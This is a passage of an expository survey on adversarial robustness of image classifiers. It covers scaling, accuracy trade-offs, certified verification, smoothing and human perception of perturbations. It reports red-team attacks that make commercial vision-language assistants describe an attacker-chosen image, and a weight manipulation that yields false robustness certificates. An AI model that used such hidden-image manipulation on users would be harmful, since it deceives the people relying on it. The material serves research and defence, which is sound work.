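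The formula implies that the network and a high-quality dataset should grow at about the same rate, and that the previous record-holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger network.

It also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited and perfectly realistic training images. People scored about the same in the team's small study, in which some of the attacked images no longer showed the original object. Training the team's record network took a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Reaching the 90% level would take about 10³⁰, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

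The plateau is better supported than the estimate of the computation needed to reach it. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more complex formula to the runs on all seven sets of images, and it gave a similar plateau, with E at 0.52 for perfectly realistic images, compared with 0.48 from the first formula. The computation estimate extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion, to a part of the curve that is almost flat, where a small error in E would change the result enormously. It also assumes WideResNets and current training methods. Wu and colleagues' transformer suggests that other designs can do slightly better, but a gain of one point is no evidence that they would avoid the plateau.

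### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Papers on robust classifiers usually give clean and robust accuracy but not the clean accuracy that ordinary training would have achieved. *VanillaBench* supplies this comparison for the models on RobustBench. The gaps below are in percentage points of clean accuracy:

| Dataset and budget | Average gap to an ordinary network of the same or a similar design | Same, exact matches only | Average gap to the best ordinary classifier | Gap to the best for the ten most robust models |
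|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 | 13.1 |

Comparing the second and third columns comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training. The gap to the best classifier also reflects differences in design and training data, since some of the best ordinary classifiers trained on very large outside image collections. Even the matched comparison is rough, because *VanillaBench* takes the ordinary accuracies from published papers and software libraries. Many of the robust CIFAR networks trained on synthetic images, while the published ordinary ones generally did not, so the gaps may understate how much adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy.

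*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) makes a cleaner comparison by training the same three ImageNet transformers both ordinarily and adversarially. With ordinary training, they classified 80.4% to 82.7% of unperturbed images correctly. Adversarial training at ε = 4/255 lowered that accuracy by about 10 points.

On CIFAR-10, robust classifiers now lose fairly little clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues' transformer has a clean accuracy of 95.76%, above the 94.78% of the undefended network on RobustBench. But the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%, so the transformer still makes more than eight times as many errors on clean images.

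### Is the cost unavoidable?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that for some problems, any training method that makes a classifier robust also makes it less accurate. In their example, each input has one reliable value and many weak ones. The reliable value is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Suppose there are 10,000 weak values, each with a mean of 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, and a standard deviation of 1. Each is almost useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time.

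An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift the average of every weak value from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the classifier that relies on them wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the reliable value is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, since a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1. Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces this tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. In this example, a classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so one that is right 99% of the time on clean inputs is right at most 19% of the time under attack.

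Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (2020) that photographs do not resemble this example, because images of different classes are too far apart. A classifier can be robust at two differently labelled images only if they are more than 2ε apart, or about 0.063 when ε is 8/255. The closest such pair in CIFAR-10 is about 0.21 apart. A classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest photograph in the dataset would therefore be right everywhere within ε of those photographs. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods, which produce networks whose answers change too abruptly or whose robustness does not carry over to new images.

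The distances rule out pairs of photographs so close together that no classifier could be robust at both, but they don't rule out the kind of obstacle that Tsipras and colleagues described. If we drew 50,000 inputs from the example with 10,000 weak values, random variation would keep even the closest pair from different classes about 4 apart, far more than the required 0.12. The inputs would pass the separation test even though the trade-off is proved for them. A nearest-neighbour classifier would be robust at all 50,000 but do little better than guessing on new ones.

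The results with synthetic data are better evidence for Yang and colleagues' conclusion. If the trade-off were as strict for CIFAR-10 as in the constructed example, extra training images could not have raised clean and robust accuracy by 17 points each. Some of the loss in clean accuracy therefore comes from how researchers train these networks, but nobody has shown that all of it does. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the most robust models are still 21 and 13 points behind the best ordinary ones.

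## Can robustness over the whole ball be proved?

Robustness over the whole ball can be proved for some networks and some images, but for far fewer images than appear robust under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best classifiers keep about 75% accuracy under attack, while certified accuracy has reached only about 42%.

The ball contains far too many images to test one by one, so a proof has to cover all of them together. A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. It works with the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of another class. If the margin over every other class stays above 0 throughout the ball, the classifier is right everywhere in it.

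An attack finds an image in the ball with a low margin, which gives an upper bound on the smallest margin there. A verifier computes a lower bound. The classifier is not robust at the original image if the upper bound is below 0, and it is robust if the lower bound is above 0. Otherwise, the question stays open. The true robust accuracy over a test set therefore lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

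### Why exact verification is hard

Most verifiers handle networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, s) from an input s. A ReLU is called active if s is positive and inactive otherwise. Once we fix which ReLUs are active, the network is a linear function, and standard methods quickly find its minimum. But n ReLUs can be active or inactive in up to 2ⁿ combinations.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. They showed that a network can encode any 3-SAT problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not C" is 1 − C. For a clause with the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, the expression

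1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. A network that adds up these expressions for k clauses can output k only if some choice satisfies them all. (Further ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every 3-SAT problem, and nobody knows an algorithm that is.

The theorem is about the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. Those ReLUs allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive states, but the program could ignore many of the ReLUs. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. However, the collision-avoidance networks take in only a few readings about the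 speed and course of two aircraft, far fewer inputs than the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 classifier.

### Interval bounds by hand

The cheapest verifiers give up exactness and push the whole box through the network at once. Suppose a network with two inputs has the margin

m = 0.3 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

We want to know whether m stays positive around the input (0.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.1. Interval bound propagation computes a range for each quantity in turn:

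1. Both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. Each difference, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, lies between −0.2 and 0.2.
3. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 0.2.
4. The margin lies between 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1 and 0.3.

The lower bound is negative, so it doesn't prove robustness, but the network is robust here. The two differences have opposite signs, so at most one ReLU can be positive at a time, and the margin never falls below 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Step 4 gives a bound that is too low because it treats the two ReLUs as if both could take their largest values at once.

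If a layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b, input ranges with centres c and half-widths r give output ranges with centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. These ranges are exact for a single linear layer, and they give the same robustness radius as the formula for linear classifiers. Stacking layers introduces error, because the calculation for each new layer leaves out how the previous layer's outputs depend on each other.

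Splitting the box at x₁ = x₂ makes the proof work for this example. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU is 0 and the first is at most 0.2, so m is at least 0.1. Where x₁ < x₂, the ReLUs swap roles and the bound is the same. The two cases cover the whole box, so m is at least 0.1 throughout it.

### Linear bounds and branch and bound

Linear bounds can prove the same result without a split. When s = x₁ − x₂ is between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(s) is never above the line 0.5s + 0.1, which joins the ends of its graph. Likewise, ReLU(−s) is never above −0.5s + 0.1, so the two ReLUs add up to at most (0.5s + 0.1) + (−0.5s + 0.1) = 0.2. The terms in s cancel because each bound is a formula in the inputs, whereas an interval is only a pair of numbers.

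Linear bounds can also be too loose. Consider the margin

m = 0.25 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

on the same box. Its true minimum is 0.05. Intervals give −0.15 and linear bounds give −0.05, so neither proves anything. Branch and bound combines linear bounds with splitting:

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, the first ReLU is 0 and the second is at most 0.2. The margin is at least 0.05, and this part needs no further work.
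- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, the first ReLU is active, but the linear bound is still −0.05. The program splits this part again.
  - If x₁ ≤ x₂, the second ReLU is 0 and the first is at most 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.05.
  - If x₁ ≥ x₂, both ReLUs are active and add up to 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 0.2. The margin is again at least 0.05.

The program needed three cases instead of all four combinations, because one split made the other unnecessary in half of the box. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) explains that each split creates two new problems, one for each state of a ReLU. With enough time, such a search either completes the proof or finds a counterexample, so the method is called complete. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, works this way and tightens its linear bounds as it goes. Testers stop it after a time limit, so some images remain undecided.

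Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) applied three incomplete methods to the same small MNIST network at ε = 0.1. Linear bounds certified 12.31% of images. Their own method, which also tracks some products of pairs of values inside the network, certified 52.31% in about 19 seconds per image. A semidefinite method, which tracks all such products, certified 86.15% but took five and a half hours per image. Since 90% of the images withstood projected gradient descent, the 12.31% figure was due much more to weak linear bounds than to a weak network. The comparison somewhat favours the semidefinite method, because the network was trained with a penalty based on that method.

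### Training networks that can be verified

Verifiers can certify very few images for adversarially trained networks. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) adversarially trained a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It kept 41.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, but branch and bound certified none of the first 500 test images, with up to 600 seconds for each. At 2/255, a similar network kept 73.26% accuracy under attack, and the verifier certified 1.2% of images. Nobody knows how much of the gap comes from images on which the network is robust but the verifier ran out of time.

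Certified training tries to produce networks that are easier to verify. Adversarial training minimises the loss under attack, while certified training computes interval bounds for the margins and minimises the loss that would result if every margin took its lowest value at once:

loss under attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss from interval bounds

These bounds depend on how a network computes its output as well as on the output itself, so training can tighten them. The first example could be written as 0.3 + (x₁ − x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which has the same value for every input but an interval bound of −0.3 instead of −0.1. Certified training favours weights that give tight bounds. It can also leave fewer ReLUs that switch between active and inactive inside the box, so branch and bound has fewer to split on.

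Networks trained with tighter bounds usually turn out worse than those trained with looser ones. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work's explanation that tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and harder to minimise.

Training on intervals alone costs a lot of clean accuracy, so recent methods mix the two losses:

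(1 − α) × loss under attack + α × loss from interval bounds

The mixture may be below the true worst-case loss, but the certificates remain valid because the verifier checks the finished network over the full ball. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, also trains the network to imitate the internal representations of an adversarially trained one. AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, trains it to imitate the class scores instead.

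A different approach is to use a Lipschitz network, which is designed so that its output cannot change quickly as the input changes. In SortNet, from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), each score changes by at most the infinity norm of the change in the image. With a budget of 8/255, the top score can fall by at most 8/255 and any other can rise by at most 8/255, so the prediction is certified if the top score leads by more than 16/255. Checking this takes a single run of the network.

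### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

| Budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Intervals only | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Intervals only | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |

The CC-Dist figures are De Palma's averages over six runs, and the others come from Melis and colleagues' comparison. With generated images added to its training data, SortNet reached 41.78% in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), a gain of 1.39 points. Wu and colleagues' adversarially trained transformer gained far more from synthetic images.

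At 8/255, a better verifier would hardly help these networks. CC-Dist's networks averaged 36.40% accuracy under AutoAttack, only 1.35 points above their certified accuracy, and a better verifier could at most close that gap. The networks themselves are much less robust than the best adversarially trained ones. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this budget, since SortNet does better. At 2/255 the gap is about six points, so a better verifier could help more.

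Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned interval-based methods with equal effort and compared them across many trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. They conclude that progress at 8/255 has stalled. Training on intervals, which dates from 2018, still gave some of the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy when it was well tuned.

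They also warn that researchers commonly tune their methods on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images instead, every method did worse on CIFAR-10, so published figures probably somewhat overestimate certified accuracy on new photographs. Small leads between methods also mean little because a method's result can change with the training set-up. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist in their own set-up, it certified 59.80% at 2/255, almost five points less than De Palma reported.

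The time verification takes also limits research. Checking the networks that Kaulen and colleagues had selected for just one method at ε = 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut the total to 208 hours and left the best trade-offs unchanged.

Results on other datasets vary widely. AD-CERT certifies 93.98% of MNIST digits at ε = 0.3. CC-Dist certifies 14.12% of ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels at ε = 1/255, and its clean accuracy is 28.62%.

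### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no analysis of the network's layers, so it works with networks of any size. It replaces a classifier f with a smoothed classifier g, which adds random noise to the image many times and returns the class that f gives most often. The standard version, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), uses Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If f gives the top class with probability p, then g gives the same answer everywhere within the Euclidean distance

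R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is again the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. To see why, think of the noisy copies as a cloud around the image. The attacker moves the cloud, trying to push more than half of it out of the region that f assigns to the top class. This is easiest if the region ends at a flat boundary straight ahead. A share p of the cloud is inside, so the boundary is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre, and the attacker has to move the cloud that far.

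For σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and the radius is 0.5. In practice p is unknown, so Jung and Szyller estimate it from 10,000 noisy copies of each image and use a lower limit that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If this limit is below 50%, the classifier abstains. The certificate is therefore a statistical guarantee, and it applies to g, not to the original network.

A Euclidean guarantee is much weaker under an infinity-norm budget. The corners of the ε-ball are at distance ε√n from its centre, so the ball fits inside a Euclidean ball of radius R only if ε is at most R/√n. For CIFAR-10, √n is about 55, so a Euclidean radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness only up to an ε of about 2.3/255. For ImageNet, √n is about 388, and the same radius guarantees robustness only up to 0.33/255, less than one brightness level. The smoothed classifier may well be robust at larger ε, but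 the theorem doesn't prove it.

Covering the whole ball at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 takes a Euclidean radius of 1.74, which is about seven standard deviations of the noise when σ = 0.25. To establish a high enough p, testers would need roughly four trillion noisy copies of each image, all classified the same way. If they use 10,000 copies and all get the same answer, the guarantee reaches only 3.7/255. Stronger noise would lower the required p, to 96% at σ = 1, but noise of that strength made MNIST digits hardly readable in Szegedy and colleagues' work.

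Smoothing is also slow. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that it usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per image, and that f normally has to be trained on noisy images, which can lower its accuracy on clean ones. The paper's method replaces most of the runs with a formula that treats part of the network as linear near the image. This is much faster, but the guarantee depends on how accurate the approximation is.

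Many Lipschitz networks also give Euclidean guarantees, which shrink by the same factor of √n when converted to the infinity norm. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends the approach to networks with a billion weights and tests them on CIFAR-10 at Euclidean radii from 36/255 to 108/255. Guarantees at these radii cover infinity-norm changes of about 0.65 to 1.95 brightness levels.

### What a certificate covers

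A certificate applies to one set of weights, one image and one box. Retraining or compressing the network therefore requires a new certificate. A certified accuracy of 40% means that 40% of the test images have individual proofs, which don't cover new images. Fast methods can certify a new image when it arrives, but without its true label they can show only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct.

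Most certificates also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round the result of every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether this matters for a certifier of Euclidean robustness that had been formally proved correct. For ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search found none among the ordinary test images at the standard radii.

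An attacker who controls the weights can make rounding errors worse. Murray added 1,000,000 to every value in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But near a million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so the addition rounds each value to a multiple of 0.0625. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test digits correctly, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000. For 24 of those, Murray found an 8-bit image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced at least 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued. Murray's new certifier adds a bound on the rounding errors and rejects all of these false certificates.

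Even a correct certificate relies on the assumption that the original label holds throughout the box, and an MNIST classifier with a valid certificate can label digits inside the box differently than people do.

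## Can people see the perturbations, and would an attacker care?

Papers often call adversarial changes "imperceptible", which can mean three things. A change is undetectable if people cannot tell the altered image from the original, even side by side. It is label-preserving if people still give the image the same label, whether or not they notice the change. An image is unsuspicious if it doesn't make a viewer think someone has tampered with it, and such an image may have no original.

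If an attacker draws a red line across a photograph of a cat, people will still label it a cat, but they can see the line. If the attacker replaces the photograph with an ordinary one of a dog, the label changes, but the image arouses no suspicion. Undetectable changes preserve the label, because people who cannot tell two images apart have no basis for labelling them differently.

### How often people notice

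Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested whether people can spot adversarial changes without the original for comparison. They recruited 330 people online and showed each of them 50 pictures of birds, 224 by 224 pixels. The pictures came from ten photographs, each shown unaltered and attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Before starting, participants saw a clean picture beside one altered at 8/255, then a second pair with one altered at 1/255, to show them how hard the task could be.

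Participants spotted over 80% of the altered pictures at 8/255 and more than half at 4/255. They did poorly at 2/255 and almost always missed the changes at 1/255.

The task was easier than noticing an attack in everyday life. Participants knew what to look for and saw each bird several times, and four out of five pictures contained a change. They can't have just called every picture altered, which would have been right 80% of the time, because they would then have caught the changes at 1/255 too.

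Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found much lower rates for an attack on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Participants saw 25 altered and 25 clean images in random order and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". The results are averages over ten groups of people:

| Budget | Altered images flagged | Clean images wrongly flagged | Correct answers overall |
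|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 70% |

At 8/255, people did only slightly better than the 50% they would have got right by guessing. About a fifth of the images they flagged at that budget were clean.

The two studies used different photographs, attacks and proportions of altered images, so neither 80% nor 27.4% is a general detection rate for 8/255. A second test by Zhao and colleagues shows how much visibility depends on the attack. Ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all at 16/255. The researchers told them that half of the images were altered, although all of them were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and 32% and 30% from the other two. These figures show how the attacks compare but are not detection rates, because picking 20 of 40 images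 fixes the average at 50%.

The attack that people picked most often changed pixel values by about 14 levels on average, and the two they picked least often changed them by 8 to 10. But the attack with the largest average change, 15 levels, was only the second most picked, so the pattern of the changes matters as well as their size.

An attacker can fool an undefended classifier without visibly changing the image. In Redgrave and Czajka's tests, AutoAttack at 1/255 reduced an ordinary bird classifier's accuracy from 73.72% to 0.15%. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) reports that an attack at 2/255 on models that infer an image's origin from its pixels produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer in 45 of 50 cases. At 8/255, the attack succeeded in all 50.

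Robust training can push the attacker towards changes that people are more likely to notice, but this helps only if somebody looks at the images. One of Redgrave and Czajka's adversarially trained bird classifiers was right on 43.95% of images at a perturbation budget of 1/255 but only 5.60% at 8/255.

### Why the same ε can be obvious or invisible

A change of a given size is easier to see on a smooth area than on a textured one. Suppose four neighbouring pixels in a clear sky all have the value 200, and an attack changes them by +8, −8, +8 and −8. The new values are 208, 192, 208 and 192, so a pattern with steps of 16 levels appears where there was none. In a patch of fur with the values 90, 150, 110 and 170, the same attack gives 98, 142, 118 and 162. The differences between neighbouring values fall from 40 to 60 levels to 24 to 44, so the patch still looks like fur. Vision researchers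 call this masking, because the detail already in the picture hides the added detail.

No norm can capture this effect, because a norm measures only the change, which is identical in the sky and the fur. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) argues more generally that no norm can represent perceived distance, because whether people detect a perturbation depends on the image it is applied to. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) also objects that norms treat all pixels alike, although pixels on edges and in eye-catching regions matter more to people.

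Many researchers use automatic similarity scores instead of asking people. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches at the same position in both images, and gives identical images a score of 1. LPIPS compares how a neural network represents the two images, and gives identical images a score of 0. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, used both scores to compare their own attack with two harmless operations:

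| Change | LPIPS (lower is more similar) | SSIM (higher is more similar) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| JPEG compression at quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The attack changes the image more than light compression does, by both scores. Its change is about as large as the crop's on LPIPS but much smaller on SSIM, which penalises the crop heavily because cropping moves the picture's contents out of alignment. Khanmohammadi and colleagues say that a minority of their changes are perceptible on close inspection.

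Two attacks with the same ε can get very different perceptual-distance scores. *VeilLens* (2026) compares two methods on street photographs, both limited to 8/255. The first altered 99.3% of the pixels and the second 61.3%, and the first's LPIPS score was 7.7 times as high. But such scores cannot replace a study with human viewers. In the behavioural experiments of *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), pixel norms, SSIM and distances inside a deep network all failed to match human perception.

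### What attackers need

All this matters for security only if attackers need to hide their changes. Gilmer and colleagues, who questioned the narrow definition of adversarial examples in *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, doubt that they do. They want security research to start from a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, wants and is able to change. For the last of these, they distinguish five degrees of freedom:

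| Type of input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image with changes that nobody can detect | No compelling case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image with any changes that keep its content | Pirated sports broadcast |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine | Disguise worn past a face-recognition camera and guards |
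| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam, working malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Fooling the face lock of a stolen phone |

The ε-ball comes closest to the first row. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found no convincing example. Subtlety often helps an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery or making the attack easier to deny. But an attacker who fails with a hidden change can usually try a visible one or start from another image.

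In their pirated-broadcast example, someone streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid. An automated system compares streams with the original and shuts down copies. The pirate has to keep the match watchable, but the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border. Real pirates already do such things, and some film a television screen. These changes preserve the content but move the frames far outside any ε-ball in common use.

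Papers on small perturbations often use the example of an attacker who slightly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misses it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs also blow over in the wind.

They also attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attempts to break it at ε = 0.3. When they could change background pixels by any amount but had to leave the digit itself alone, they reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, and the digits remained easy to read. Drawing a straight line across a digit at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts. Both attacks could change pixels by more than 0.3, so robustness within that limit did not protect the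 network.

An attacker who can choose the photograph needs no perturbation and can submit ordinary photographs until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training usually makes this easier because it lowers clean accuracy. Goodfellow disagreed with the paper's other authors about how much the number of errors matters. He argued that security also depends on whether errors are easy to find, whether an attacker can repeat them reliably, and whether many models share them. Errors found with the fast gradient sign method do well on all three, although they occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of images.

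### Stripes that mislead a stereo camera

A recent attack on stereo cameras uses patterns that anyone can see. Such a camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions, and a program looks for the same point in both. The closer an object is, the more it shifts between the pictures. If the object has identical stripes, a stripe in one picture resembles several in the other, and the program may match the wrong stripes and miscalculate the distance.

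Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to control this error. With one commercial camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. In a driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous-driving framework. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, according to the University of Florida news article *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). Ordinary objects such as striped fences can cause the same error without an attacker.

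This was a demonstration by researchers, and the cameras were estimating distances, not assigning classes. It still supports Gilmer and colleagues' argument, because someone who wants to make a car brake has no reason to stay within 8/255. People can see the stripes on a surface but may not find them suspicious.

### Cases where hiding helps

The best candidate for an attack that requires hidden changes came later and concerns paper ballots. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, consider an attacker who has taken control of a ballot printer. The printer adds faint noise to the empty bubble next to one candidate's name so that a classifier counts it as filled in. Voters must not notice the noise, and they know what an empty bubble looks like, so even a small visible mark could give the attack away.

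The threat is hypothetical, because Kamal and colleagues did not attack any model used in US elections. It also gives little reason to use the infinity norm in particular. They printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial examples. Attacks with an infinity-norm or Euclidean budget were the most effective on digital images, but after printing and scanning, attacks with an L1 or Euclidean budget were the most effective, depending on the model.

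Subtle changes also help people who want to pass off an AI-generated picture as a photograph. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that larger changes fool detectors more often but may reveal that someone has tampered with the image. The altered picture only has to look unsuspicious on its own, because the attacker can choose which picture to start from and nobody else has seen the original.

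Vision-language models make such situations more common, because a person and a model often look at the same picture. If a user asks an assistant about a photograph, an attacker may want the user to see nothing unusual while the assistant describes something else. Without access to the models' internals, Zhao and colleagues measured how often their attack made commercial models describe an image the researchers had chosen instead of the one shown.

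| Budget | Three GPT-6 models | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 13–20% | 20% | 57% |
| 8/255 | 44–51% | 69% | 98% |
| 16/255 | 58–68% | 94% | 100% |

At 8/255, the attack often worked on models in current use, while people who were looking for changes flagged only 27.4% of the altered images. An attacker can therefore realistically succeed against these models within this small budget, but may have little reason to stay within it. Software agents process many images that no person ever looks at, and an attacker who controls one can change it as much as necessary. Even when a person does look, the attacker can often choose a picture in which the changes are hard to see.

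### Reasons to study the ball anyway

One reply to Gilmer and colleagues is that the ball is a minimum test. An attacker who may make large changes to an image file may also make small ones, so a classifier that fails inside the ball also fails against less restricted attackers. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* calls robustness in a norm a reasonable lower bound on robustness as people would measure it. This argument justifies worrying about a classifier that fails the test, but it gives little reason to trust one that passes, as the MNIST network with the altered backgrounds shows.

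Another reply is that a research field needs a problem to measure progress on. The ε-ball provides one because each altered image keeps the original's label. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that clear rules made it easier for others to build on earlier work. They object that the best methods train directly for the test and that the resulting robustness does not seem to carry over to other threat models. They suggest presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security. Goodfellow defends it as basic research that may later help with security.

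In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues give a reason to study robustness that does not depend on attackers. Even on tasks where a network is more accurate than people, small changes to the input can often reduce its accuracy to the level of random guessing or below. They take this as a sign that people and machines make decisions in fundamentally different ways, and suggest robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary accuracy. They also note that people who see an image only briefly appear vulnerable to some adversarial examples, so the difference is not absolute.

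The changes do not have to be invisible for any of these purposes. A network that labels a slightly grainy photo of a cat as a dog has made a mistake that people do not make, even if everyone can see the grain. But comparing the network with people is fair only if people still see a cat in the changed photo.

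## Does the ball contain images whose true label has changed?

At commonly used budgets, the ball around some images does contain images whose true label has changed. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Tramèr and colleagues changed what people saw in about a fifth of the digits they tried. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the evidence comes mainly from one small study, which suggests that an attack can alter about 7% of the test images so much that their original labels no longer fit. A classifier that labels the original correctly and gives the same answer throughout such a ball is robust there, but it is wrong about every image whose true label has changed.

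In the extreme case of ε = 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same uniform grey picture, so a classifier that was robust at every test image would have to give them all the same label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that no change to an image can alter such a classifier's answer, even a change that turns it into a picture of something else.

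The grey picture shows nothing recognisable, so people would not give it a new label. It rules out a budget of 0.5 but leaves smaller ones open. With white ink (1) on a black background (0), an attacker can darken the ink to 1 − ε and brighten the background to ε, which leaves a contrast of 1 − 2ε. That is 0.4 at ε = 0.3, 0.2 at ε = 0.4 and 0 at ε = 0.5. Well before the whole picture turns grey, the attacker can fade out one stroke and draw another.

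### Why no single ε fits every image

Distances between MNIST digits provide a good argument for using the infinity norm. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) compared the distances between different digits with those between a digit and noisy copies of it. In the L0, L1 and Euclidean measures, some digits of another class were closer than the noisy copies. One 7 and one 9, for example, were only 19.9 apart in the L1 norm but 0.996 apart in the infinity norm, which is almost the maximum. Judging by such pairs, a budget of 0.3 looks too small to change a digit's true label.

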